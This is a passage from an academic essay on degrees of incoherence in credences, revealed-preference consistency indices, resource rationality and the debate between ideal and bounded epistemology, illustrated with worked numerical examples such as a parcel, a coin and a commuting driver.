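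| Credence that it arrives | Credence that it does not | Error if it arrives | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she moves to 0.6 and 0.4, she becomes more accurate whether or not the parcel arrives. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 would stop bookmakers from exploiting her, but would make her less accurate than before if the parcel doesn't arrive. The only coherent pairs sure to improve her accuracy have a first credence between about 0.588 and 0.608.

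### Why approach an ideal nobody can reach

Philosophers such as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga argued that ideal rationality has little to do with people, who cannot attain it. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable ideal can still matter if it lets us make sense of better and worse approximations. He compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but she can still use the specification to judge which of two parts is better, and it gives her a reason to improve her tools.

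The analogy works for cylinders because a rounder part fits the machine better. A defender of coherence has to identify a similar benefit and say what counts as being closer to coherence. Zynda's own ordering depended on how much of a person's set of credences is coherent. As he acknowledged, it ranks someone low if all her credences are very slightly off, even though tiny changes would make her coherent.

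The philosopher Julia Staffel took up this problem in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (Konek 2022) describes her strategy. She looks for a value, such as accuracy, that explains why full coherence is good, and shows that people can have more or less of it. She then chooses a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer brings more of that value.

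De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, had already proved the central result for accuracy. If someone moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, every step makes her less incoherent and, whatever the truth is, more accurate. Halfway along, at 0.65 and 0.45, the woman has halved her sure loss and gained 0.015 in accuracy for certain, three-quarters of what she would gain by becoming fully coherent.

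The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. One requirement is that the measure be *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects her own credences to score better than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, but the sum of the sizes of the errors is not. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects that credence to have an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but expects a credence of 1 to have an error of only 0.3.

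The unsquared measure also removes the reward for becoming coherent. By that measure, the woman's errors are 0.8 if the parcel arrives and 1.2 if it doesn't, and moving to the coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 changes neither figure. The measure of distance must match the measure of inaccuracy, as squared distance matches squared error. De Bona and Staffel suggest that we can treat a conflict between two measures as an argument against one of them. That is reasonable if we have independent grounds for rejecting that one, as we do here.

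Their result compares a person with how she would be after a particular change, so it doesn't show that less incoherent people are better off in general. Suppose a neighbour has a credence of 0.2 that the parcel will arrive and 0.85 that it won't. He is much less incoherent than the woman, since his credences add to 1.05 and his distance from the nearest coherent pair is only 0.00125. But if the parcel arrives, his error is 1.36 and hers is 0.34.

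The philosopher Giacomo Molinari proved that a person's distance from coherence equals the largest gain in accuracy that she could be certain of making. The woman is passing up a guaranteed gain of 0.02, and her neighbour is passing up one of 0.00125. If accuracy is all that matters, her neighbour is better in some respect only if it is better to pass up a smaller guaranteed gain. Molinari leaves open whether it is.

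The principle has some appeal. Someone who turns down a free $90 has made a worse mistake than someone who turns down a free $1. But the person who turned down $90 may still be richer, and the neighbour may likewise be further from the truth. On this reading, someone with a low degree of incoherence makes good use of the opinions she has, though those opinions may be bad.

### Where the guarantee stops

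The nearest coherent credences may not be the best ones to aim for. In Konek's main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, which is right, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, would reduce his error from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands.

But he obviously ought to change only his credence in tails, to 0.8. This isn't guaranteed to help, because his error would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads. But it would be only 0.08 if the coin landed tails, so his expected error is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32, well below 0.5. Staffel does not offer the guaranteed route as general advice. It is a sensible default for someone with nothing else to go on, but Joshua knows the chances.

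Konek also uses the coin to show that someone can become harder to exploit and yet make worse choices. Suppose Joshua must pick one of two gambles. One pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the other loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the second, which is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6 on average. If he first raises that credence to 0.5, he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8 on average. Raising his credence protects him from a sure loss to a bookmaker, but it also leads him to pick a gamble worth 0.8 less on average.

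Konek therefore proposes to measure the practical value of credences by how well they guide decisions. Suppose the woman waiting for the parcel can buy a bet that pays 1 if it arrives, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she buys whenever the price is below her credence of 0.7. Her average loss is then half the squared error of her credence. If the parcel is coming, she wrongly refuses prices between 0.7 and 1, which loses her 0.3<sup>2</sup>/2 = 0.045 on average. If it isn't coming, she wrongly accepts prices below 0.7, which loses her 0.7<sup>2</sup>/2 = 0.245.

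If someone faces prices like these, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 is therefore sure to improve both her accuracy and her decisions, when bets on the two claims are taken together. If some prices are more common than others, a different strictly proper measure applies. Konek shows that if the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. This is a better defence of approximate coherence than one based on bookmakers, because most people seldom deal with them.

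Learning causes a different problem. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, points out that an incoherent person who updates in the usual Bayesian way may become more or less coherent, depending on the evidence. Suppose someone's credences in a claim and its negation are 0.95 and 0.1, which add up to 1.05, and she updates each separately by multiplying its odds. If she gets evidence that is nine times as likely when the claim is true, her credences become about 0.994 and 0.012, which add up to 1.006. If she gets evidence that favours the negation just as strongly, the same method gives about 0.68 and 0.5, which add up to 1.18.

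Babic concludes that comparisons between incoherent people depend too much on luck. This counts against judging someone's rationality by her degree of incoherence at one moment, though a theorist could average over the evidence she was likely to encounter. Whether she should update this way is also unclear. In *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), De Bona and Staffel note that the standard rule is not defined for incoherent credences, and they use bets to work out how a good plan would update them.

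David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, past a certain point, ways of thinking that make judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. Suppose one forecaster gives every claim and its negation a credence of one-half. She is coherent about each pair, and her total squared error is always 0.5. Another forecaster always gives the true claim 0.9 and the false one 0.2. He is incoherent, but his error is only 0.05. He could become coherent by moving to 0.85 and 0.15, but this would reduce his error only to 0.045, a tiny improvement compared with his lead over the other forecaster. He would be foolish to give up his methods to become coherent.

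### How consistent people's choices are

Economists face a similar problem with choices, because a single contradiction shows that a buyer is not maximising any fixed utility function. Suppose apples are $1 and oranges $2, and a man spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next week apples are $2 and oranges $1, and he spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. In each week, the other week's bundle would have cost only $8. In the first week he could have bought the second bundle and $2 of extra fruit, so he seems to prefer the first bundle. By the same reasoning, his choice in the second week suggests the opposite preference.

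He violates the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, which says that if a chain of his choices reveals that he likes X at least as much as Y, he must never buy Y when X is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when maximising some utility function that increases with quantity would produce them. In 1972 Afriat proposed an index of how nearly a person satisfies the axiom. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same fraction when working out what else the buyer could have afforded, and find the smallest reduction that removes all violations of the axiom.

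The fruit buyer's index is 0.8. If we treat his $10 as $8, the other bundle is only just affordable each week, and he could be indifferent between the two. Roughly, he wastes up to a fifth of his money. If the first bundle had cost $9.90 in the second week, the index would be 0.99, because we could explain the contradiction by supposing that he overlooked 10 cents. However, the index depends only on the most serious contradiction, so a man who contradicts himself at this level once gets the same 0.8 as a man who does it every week.

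Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used the index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* to study 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts. The exchange rate varied between rounds. In one round, for example, a participant might be able to choose 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mixture on the line between them. At the end, the computer selected one round and one of the two accounts at random and paid €0.25 for each point in it. The study needed many varied rounds because the test can detect inconsistent choices only when a participant's budgets cross. If her budget grows while prices stay the same, her choices can never contradict each other, however carelessly she makes them.

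The average index was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical participant's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes, less educated people scored 2.6 points lower than more educated people, and women scored 2.4 points lower than men.

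Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Their main analysis covered 517 households, used the score of the person most involved in each household's finances, and adjusted for income, education, occupation and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, and estimates across their analyses ranged from 15 to 19 per cent. The estimate hardly changed when they added the household's income from two earlier years. The evidence was weaker (p = 0.054) when they analysed wealth in euros instead of percentage differences.

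It is surprising that 25 small choices predict anything about wealth, which depends on decades of much larger ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that the index reflects an ability to make good decisions that also helps people outside the laboratory. But causation could also run the other way, because people with more money to manage get more practice at weighing such trade-offs.

Someone can score high on the index and still choose badly. A participant who puts every point into the second account scores a perfect 1, because she chooses as if she wanted only points in that account. But when she could have put 100 points in the first account and can put only 50 in the second, she takes an even chance of 50 or nothing over an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is a mistake whatever she thinks about risk. Choi and colleagues catch such mistakes by adding a mirror image of each choice, with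 the two accounts swapped, and recalculating the index. The average then falls from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people almost always put everything into the same account, so the drop must come mainly from less extreme mistakes.

Someone can also become more consistent by thinking less. A participant who always divides her points equally will score 1 without considering the exchange rate. Choi and colleagues point out that a simple rule adopted to cope with a complicated problem can produce consistent choices that do not match a person's real preferences. A low score can also mislead if the person's tastes changed between rounds.

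### When nobody can gain much from an agent's mistakes

The woman's sure loss is closely related to her distance from coherence. If each bet's stake is capped at 1, the most a bookmaker can be sure of winning from her is 0.2. To become coherent, she would also have to change her credences by a total of 0.2, either by changing both by 0.1 or by changing only one by 0.2.

*Arbitrage* is making a sure profit from inconsistent prices or odds, and an ideal agent offers no opportunity for it. In *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, Nascimento (2023) proves a general result that if the possible gain from arbitrage is at most some small number ε when the stakes are limited to 1, then the agent's behaviour is within ε of what some rational model predicts. The reverse is also true.

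One application is to people who choose differently on different occasions. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, each 80 per cent of the time. The rational model is someone who ranks the drinks consistently on each occasion, though her ranking may vary with her mood. Any ranking of the three drinks agrees with at most two of those three choices, so she could make them at most two-thirds of the time on average, compared with his 80 per cent.

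Suppose a gambler offers the man one of the three pairs at random, winning 1 if the man makes the choice in the cycle and losing 1 if he doesn't. The gambler wins 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, but could average at most 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33 against someone who fits the rational model. The difference is 0.27. The man's distance from the model is also 0.27, measured against someone who makes each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time. For each pair, the probabilities of the two options each differ by 0.133 between the two people, and these differences add up to 0.27.

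This gives the distance a practical meaning. If someone is within 0.05 of a rational model, nobody who bets on his choices in this way can expect to do more than 0.05 better than the model allows. But the number depends on how we describe the departure. Nascimento also considers a version in which a person follows the rational model most of the time and does anything at all the rest of the time. On this version, the man whose preferences among the three drinks run in a circle would have to depart from the model 40 per cent of the time, while the first measure puts the same behaviour 0.27 away from rational.

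### When coming closer makes things worse

All these measures assume that being closer to the ideal is better, and economists have known since the 1950s that this can fail. The walker with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 ought to take her umbrella (worth 5 whatever the weather) because her evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in rain. Suppose she is too optimistic, with a credence of only 0.45 in rain, but also dreads a soaking too much and gives it a utility of −2. Leaving the umbrella then seems to be worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.6, so she takes it. If she gets over her dread and nothing else changes, leaving it seems to be worth 5.5, so she wrongly leaves it and gets wet, even though she now has one fault instead of two.

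The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general point in 1956 as the *theory of the second best*. If we can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, it may no longer be best to meet the others. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) draws the lesson for economic policy that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, asks when this happens to credences. A good sign of trouble is that we cannot find the best value for one credence without considering the others. In the parcel case, for example, if the woman can't change her credence of 0.7 that the parcel will arrive, she can become coherent only by lowering her credence that it won't to 0.3, which makes her less accurate if it doesn't come. The guarantee De Bona and Staffel proved applies only if she can adjust both credences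 together.

In Daoust's example, two norms apply to Anna's credences in A, B and not-B. Her credences in B and not-B should add up to 1. She also knows that A and B are independent and have a 0.5 chance of both being true, so her credences in A and B should multiply to 0.5. Daoust measures her total shortfall by squaring the amount by which she misses each target and adding the two squares. He then limits which combinations of credences she can have.

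Under the first limit, she can still satisfy both norms. Once he adds a second, she can't, and her best credences are 0.892 in A, 0.701 in B and 0.235 in not-B, with a total shortfall of 0.020. Her credences in B and not-B add up to only 0.936. She could make them add up to exactly 1, at about 0.79 and 0.21, but she would then fall further short of the other norm and her total shortfall would rise to 0.024, so by this measure it is better for her to be a little incoherent.

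Daoust chose the limits in his example for convenience, and real people's limits may be quite different. The example shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common, but that is enough to refute the idea that a limited person should always satisfy as many of the ideal norms as she can.

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo goes further and argues that some norms apply only to fallible people. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, explains this with a restaurant bill. An ideal agent never divides a bill incorrectly, so checking the result would waste its time, but the rest of us should sometimes check. Checking takes us further from what the ideal agent does, but it is right for us because we make mistakes. DiPaolo says something similar about disagreement. If you assessed the evidence in a trial correctly and a colleague reached the opposite verdict, an ideal agent in your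 place would ignore the colleague, but you should become less confident because you might have made a mistake.

Schwarz largely agrees but doubts that a tendency to make mistakes always changes which norms apply. If someone divides bills wrongly only because she doesn't try, the right advice is to try. This seems correct, and it means a theorist has to know why an agent falls short before deciding what the agent should do about it.

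Some philosophers prefer to grade limited agents without measuring their distance from the ideal. Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, imagines having a large and complicated body of evidence that makes rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745 likely. An ideal agent would believe exactly that. Hughes thinks he should believe only that the chance is between 0.5 and 0.8, because he can't reliably work out anything more exact. If he simply guessed 0.68, he would be very close to the ideal agent's opinion. He proposes asking instead whether a person formed her belief in a way that reliably gets such things right. This explains why the guess is worse than the range, which a measure of distance alone cannot do.

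### Adding up different kinds of inconsistency

Even where closer is better, a person can be close to the ideal in one respect and far from it in another. Daoust had to assume that Anna's two norms carry equal weight. If coherence mattered ten times as much as the other norm, the credences he found best for her would have a shortfall of about 0.057, while the coherent ones would still have 0.024, so she should be coherent after all. The probability axioms don't determine which weights are right.

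Comparing credences with choices is harder. Suppose one woman has a sure loss of 0.2 on her credences but an Afriat index of 1, and another has coherent credences but an index of 0.8. Both figures describe waste, but the sure loss is per unit staked with a bookmaker and the index is a fraction of a shopping budget. We could convert them into the money each woman will lose, but that depends on how often she bets and shops. Aronowitz argues more generally that ranking approximations to the ideal requires facts about the agent's environment. Theorists may not even agree on which standards someone like the diner violates, since that depends on what they count as her preferences.

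If one person has a smaller sure loss than another, a higher index and fewer choices that are bad whatever her attitude to risk, she is the more consistent of the two however we weigh the three measures. When the measures disagree, a theorist can still report each separately, as Choi and colleagues did with 0.881 and 0.733. To combine them into a single degree of rationality, the theorist has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

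## Judging whether an agent that does its best within limits is rational

A person can fall well short of the ideal agent on all of these measures and still make the best possible use of her time and memory. She then gets the highest score available to her under resource rationality, which scores an agent by how well it does minus a penalty for the time and memory its thinking uses. That score doesn't settle whether she is rational, a question that is easy to confuse with two others.

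### Three claims about resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths make three claims that need different kinds of support:

- **Method:** psychologists can learn how people think by assuming that they make the best use of limited resources.
- **Fact:** people really do come close to making the best use of their resources.
- **Standard:** someone who makes the best use of her resources is rational.

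They mainly treat resource rationality as a method, describing it as a device for building models, not a new standard for judging people. They write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, but also that people's ways of deciding appear "surprisingly resource-rational". Elsewhere they call it a more realistic normative standard than the classical ones, and they propose that psychologists call something a cognitive bias only if it violates this standard.

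Under that proposal, ignoring most of the evidence would no longer count as a bias if weighing it all took too long, but some careful people would count as biased. Lieder and Griffiths report that in experiments where people earn points by judging which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, participants collect too much information and would earn more points by answering sooner.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects to inferring that people are resource-rational from the success of resource-rational analysis. Adults sprint when they have to run 60 metres and jog when they have to run 1,000. Knowing how quickly muscles tire helps explain this, though the jogger is unlikely to run at exactly the best pace. The method can therefore succeed even if people are not resource-rational, so its success is poor evidence that they are.

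It is hard to judge whether a bounded agent is rational, partly because theorists can choose limits that fit the data. For example, someone who gives too little weight to the probabilities in an experiment may be choosing well from a distorted picture of them, or badly from an accurate one. Rahnev adds that people often fall short of the optimum even in laboratory tasks, which are far simpler than real life. He also argues that nobody could work out the truly optimal strategy, because this would require describing every environment that shaped the person, including those of her ancestors.

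Although this last point rules out a proof that people are optimal, a theorist can still prove that someone isn't by finding a single better strategy that person could use.

In their published reply, the two psychologists accepted most of this. They agreed that their method could not prove that people are resource-rational, even if they are. They also admitted that researchers might publish the analyses that make people look good and forget about the rest, though they had seen no evidence of it. It is therefore still unclear whether people are close to the optimum, but the standard could be correct even if everyone failed to meet it.

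### Where the standard gets its authority

Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds resource-rationality convincing as a method but not as a normative standard. He asks why anyone ought to be resource-rational, and what would count as an error for someone who ought to be resource-rational. Defenders of the classical norms can argue that incoherent people accept bets that guarantee a loss, that their beliefs are less accurate than they could be, or that people who maximise expected utility are likely to do best in the long run. Colombo doubts that these arguments also support resource-rationality.

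The arguments from betting and accuracy do not show that a resource-rational agent is rational, because they support coherence, and such an agent may be incoherent. If a bookmaker could win 20p from someone's inconsistent credences and she would need an hour to correct them, she should probably leave them alone. The long-run argument is more promising. Someone who always uses the procedure with the highest expected value, after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent thinking, can expect to do better than with any other procedure available to her. The published reply to Colombo argues similarly that resource rationality gets its authority from expected utility theory, because it applies the same principle to ways of thinking.

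A defender could instead appeal to evolution and argue that a way of thinking is good if it helps an organism survive and reproduce. Colombo replies that the defender would need independent evidence that resource-rational strategies do this, because using the same cost-benefit calculation as evidence would be circular. Even with independent evidence, the argument would show only what is good for reproduction, which is often not what people want.

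Colombo raises a harder question about errors. Lieder and Griffiths allow that people may have to use shortcuts to choose their shortcuts, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes pick the wrong one. Unless the theorist can say how close to the optimum is close enough, nobody can tell which departures are mistakes. The published reply is that we should judge a procedure by its average results over the situations a person is likely to meet, so one bad choice does not show that the procedure is bad. The reply includes the concession that any verdict has to specify the goals, limits and environment on which it depends. For example, whether it is right to spend thousands of hours on astrophysics or to remain confused about the stars may depend on how much a person values knowledge.

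An agent who follows expected utility theory chooses the best of her options, so to apply the theory to ways of thinking, we need to know which ones are options for her, and the theory doesn't specify this. Reading an encyclopedia in one second obviously isn't an option, but it is less obvious whether concentrating harder is one for someone who has never managed it. Philosophers have long disagreed about limits of this kind.

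### The case for ideal standards

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends the branch that asks what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe. Critics say the question is pointless because nobody can meet this standard. They add that if everyone is irrational, the standard can't distinguish careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists.

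Carr answers with an example. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because in the second the speaker treats Kerry's lateness as fixed. According to a standard theory in linguistics, "ought" always depends on a ranking of possibilities and on the circumstances the speaker holds fixed. On this theory, a person ought to do what they do in the best possibilities those circumstances allow.

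Carr thinks ideal and bounded norms are based on the same ranking and differ only in what is held fixed. For example, the ideal norm "You ought never to forget your evidence" sets aside the limits of memory, while the bounded norm "If you have forgotten some of it, you ought to believe what the rest supports" holds the forgetting fixed. The ideal norms apply to us as the library's deadline applies to Kerry, and the library also has rules for people who miss it.

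This explains how the ideal could apply to people who cannot reach it, but not why it is worth studying. The economist Amartya Sen objected to ideal theories of justice on the grounds that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only ideal judgements are *normatively robust*, meaning that they do not depend on convention or on an arbitrary choice of context.

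Her argument about convention starts from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci's view that we criticise one another's reasoning so that we can trust what others tell us. This works best if everyone reasons by the same rules, but several sets of rules may be equally good. For instance, one person may need to see 19 quokkas with black noses before she is 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have them, and another may need to see 23.

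People with limited minds also have to settle on a small number of rules. Carr discusses a fictional version of the mathematician Lagrange, who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The axioms imply the theorem, so the inference cannot lead from truth to falsehood, and an ideal agent could make it. Yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that a community can approve only a manageable set of rules, and that its choice among equally good sets is arbitrary.

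Carr's argument about context concerns which limits count as excuses. Epistemologists who study bounded agents excuse people for thinking slowly, having small memories and missing remote implications of what they believe, but not for using unreliable shortcuts, overrating their driving or assuming that their side in a family quarrel is morally superior. The excused limits are not more universal, since nearly everyone has some of the others. People can also improve the excused limits, because practice, mnemonics and stimulants can all help memory or reasoning. Carr concludes that wherever philosophers draw a sharp line between the two groups, they could have drawn it elsewhere.

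She does not infer that bounded norms are useless, and she thinks a complete account of them needs psychology and linguistics as well as ideal theory. But her contrast is less sharp than it seems, because ideal agents also have limited evidence. If a coin is under a cup, an ideal agent is not irrational for not knowing how it landed. Ideal theorists therefore hold the agent's evidence fixed while removing the limits on memory and computation.

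Carr has two replies. First, whether a person is rational may depend only on what is inside her mind, as many philosophers hold. Second, a requirement to believe every truth would defeat itself. Suppose it is raining and you are unsure whether it is. You would have to believe both that it is raining and that you are unsure, but believing the first would make the second false. This is a good argument against requiring omniscience, but it does not explain why the line should fall between evidence and computation. The first reply does explain this, but only for people who accept that view of rationality.

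### Thorstad's replies

*Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad 2023) gives the best-developed answer to Carr. Thorstad starts with action, where everyone agrees that limits matter. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could. He thinks the limits and costs of thinking matter in the same way. He also puts more emphasis on how people inquire than on the beliefs they end up with, and he judges a method by how well it works across an environment of similar problems.

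He replies that nothing in this account is conventional. The conventions in Carr's argument come from Dogramaci's theory of why we criticise reasoning, and a bounded theorist can reject that theory. She could say that people should think in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate or does the most good. She also has a reason to reject the theory. On Carr's reading of Dogramaci, the shared rules make no allowance for individual ability, whereas most bounded theorists think that someone who finds it easy to think for longer may have to do so.

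This is a good reply. Methods could still tie for accuracy, but a tie is not a convention. If two trains reach London at the same time, a traveller may take either, whatever other people do.

On context, Thorstad points out that a distinction can be real without being sharp. Most philosophers accept, for example, that some ignorance is culpable and some is not, although they disagree about where the line is. He proposes to hold fixed an agent's *cognitive architecture*, meaning the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity and processing speed are part of the architecture. The current contents of working memory are not, and neither is the use of an unreliable shortcut, because the same mind could have used a better one.

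This sorts most of Carr's examples correctly. Thorstad admits that unconscious bias is a difficult case, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational. Forgetting also has to be classified carefully, because limited storage is a feature of the architecture but forgetting a partner's birthday is not.

Thorstad also mentions the complaint that bounded theories depend on ordinary language. He attributes the whole set of complaints to Carr and another philosopher, Robert Pasnau, but this one is not among Carr's main charges. She comes closest to it when she says that part of a bounded epistemologist's job is to systematise everyday intuitions, such as the intuition that the fictional Lagrange was guessing. Thorstad gives no separate reply, but his own theory is not very vulnerable to the complaint, because he takes his central concepts from cognitive science and is willing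 to overrule everyday verdicts. For example, he defends posterior matching (choosing each answer about as often as it is likely to be true), although it looks careless.

### One standard or two

Thorstad distinguishes two readings of the disagreement. On the weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are compatible kinds of assessment. Someone who gives each possible millionth digit of pi a credence of 0.1 is irrational by the ideal standard and rational by the bounded one, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and the two camps make incompatible claims about it. Thorstad prefers the strong reading but does not rely on it.

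A defender of the weak reading has to show that both assessments are worth making. Carr could agree, since she thinks both are legitimate and claims only that the ideal assessment is more fundamental.

To defend the strong reading, a bounded theorist has to show that an assessment that ignores a person's limits is not about rationality at all. Thorstad supports this mainly by analogy with action, arguing that nobody thinks we ought, in some special sense of "rational", to lift a boulder that is too heavy for us. The analogy is imperfect because a person with contradictory beliefs has at least one false belief, even if she could not have noticed the contradiction, while there is nothing defective about leaving the boulder alone.

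An ideal theorist who wants a single standard has to say that a person who doesn't calculate a digit of pi is irrational but has an excuse. Someone with an excuse normally still has something to put right, but this person would waste time by calculating the digit.

Part of the conflict disappears if we judge beliefs and inquiries separately, as Thorstad does. The credences about pi are defective because they are incoherent, and the decision not to calculate is correct. These judgements conflict only if the rationality of an inquiry determines the rationality of the belief it leads to. Simon held a similar view about behaviour, which he counted as rational in one sense when it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Separate judgements seem better because a good inquiry can have a bad result, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person.

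There may be further kinds of assessment. In a Syndicate symposium on Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Alexandra Peláez points out that investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but that someone who does so can still do it well or badly, depending on how she treats her sources and the counterevidence. Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good as an inquiry, but that this does not settle whether anyone ought to conduct it. He therefore leaves room for a second kind of assessment but does not call it rationality, so the remaining disagreement is partly about how to use that word.

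Another contributor, Z Quanbeck, thinks Thorstad should accept several kinds of rational norm. Thorstad holds that the right way to inquire depends on how much good it does. Quanbeck argues that this standard is so demanding that it undermines Thorstad's defence of people who seem biased.

### Whether results about ideal agents hold for others

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals (2026)*, a reply to Carr, questions whether ideal theory can provide robust norms on its own. It argues that philosophers first need to confirm that the main results about ideal believers also hold in other conditions, and that they need the methods of non-ideal epistemology to understand what is fundamental about norms of belief.

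Carr's test is whether a norm depends on convention or context, while the reply's test is whether a result still holds when the assumptions change. An ideal agent, for instance, can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, because it can absorb the evidence without effort. Someone who finds each new clue tiring can do worse, so the result applies to agents with no limits, not to agents in general. By contrast, paying extra for something worse in every way is a mistake however limited the buyer is.

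Coherence may also fail the test, since Daoust used the example of Anna's credences to show that the best credences a limited person can have may be slightly incoherent. Carr can accept this, because she agrees that coming closer to the ideal is not always an improvement. But it weakens her case for treating the ideal as a foundation. Even if the top of the ranking does not depend on convention, we may learn little from it about how to rank the states people can actually be in.

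### One guess and four verdicts

Suppose a woman driving home has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. One of them is quicker on 70 per cent of evenings, but she has never worked out which. If she takes the slower route, she will collect her son late from nursery and pay a £10 fee. She can remember 25 evenings when she found out which route was quicker. She thinks of one of those evenings at random and takes the route that was quicker then.

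As in the earlier sampling problem, her chance of being right is 58 per cent with one memory and 61 per cent with three. With all 25 it would be 69 per cent. Suppose each memory takes up time worth 20p to her. One memory is then worth £5.80 − £0.20 = £5.60, three are worth £5.54, and all 25 are worth only £1.93. Whether she chose well depends on what we hold fixed:

| Held fixed | Best she could have done | What her guess was worth | Verdict |
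|---|---|---|---|
| Her speed and her memory | Think of one evening: £5.60 | £5.60 | Optimal |
| Only her memory | Think of all 25 in no time: £6.93 | £5.80 | Careless |
| Neither | Instantly recall every evening she has driven home: up to £7.00 | £5.80 | Further from the best |
| Everything, including her habit of acting on her first thought | Exactly what she did | £5.60 | Optimal |

(If her speed is not fixed, thinking takes no time, so the guess is worth 20p more.)

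If we hold everything about a person fixed, she could never have done better than she did, so she always counts as rational. This standard does not distinguish good thinking from bad, because nobody can fail it. The theorist therefore has to let some facts about the person vary, and needs a reason for choosing those facts over others.

### What "ought implies can" supports

An obvious reason is the principle that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. It does imply that if the driver cannot run through 25 memories in an instant, she has no duty to do so, and the second and third rows of the table do not describe any duty she has failed to meet.

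But the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not settle which sense of "can" matters. Carr says that she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton allows it and she would only need a few years of stretching. She also says that she cannot, because if she tried now she would fall on her face. Both are true. On her account of "ought", whatever a person ought to do is possible given the circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. The principle is then true whichever circumstances those are, so we cannot use it to choose them.

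It also doesn't excuse people from doing things that are possible but not worth the trouble. The driver can think of all 25 evenings, but she is justified in stopping at one because the other 24 would take £4.80 worth of time and raise her expected saving by only £1.13. Resource rationality therefore also needs the premise that costs matter, which Thorstad supports with the example of the walk from Oxford to London.

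Finally, the absence of a duty does not make someone rational. Some people with brain damage sincerely believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and invent elaborate stories to explain away proof that it is theirs. They may be unable to believe anything else, but as Carr points out, they still seem clearly irrational. At most, the principle shows that they have not violated a duty.

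### Ways of drawing the line

**Ability.** Thorstad's proposal is the most developed version of this approach. It holds fixed the driver's speed and memory capacity, but not her habit of stopping after one thought. The sensible result is that her guess is optimal when the fee is £10 but careless if she would instead miss a flight worth £1,000. In that case, one memory would be worth about £580 and all 25 about £688.

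Thorstad draws the line at architecture mainly because people cannot change it at the moment of choice, but they may be equally unable to change a lifelong habit at that moment. Tiredness is also hard to classify. If the driver is slow tonight because she slept badly, her slowness is not constant over time, but she can't do anything about it now. Lasting brain damage raises the opposite problem, because it seems to be part of the person's architecture. Thorstad counts delusional reasoning as irrational because the mind could have reasoned in another way, but that is doubtful in the case of the limb.

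We can ask what it would take to overcome each limit, instead of dividing limits into fixed and open ones. Suppose a £200 course would let the driver recall things twice as fast. She should then think of five evenings, and each choice would be worth £5.85 instead of £5.60. The course would pay for itself after about 800 evenings. If she were about to change jobs, it would be a bad investment, and we could reasonably treat her speed as fixed.

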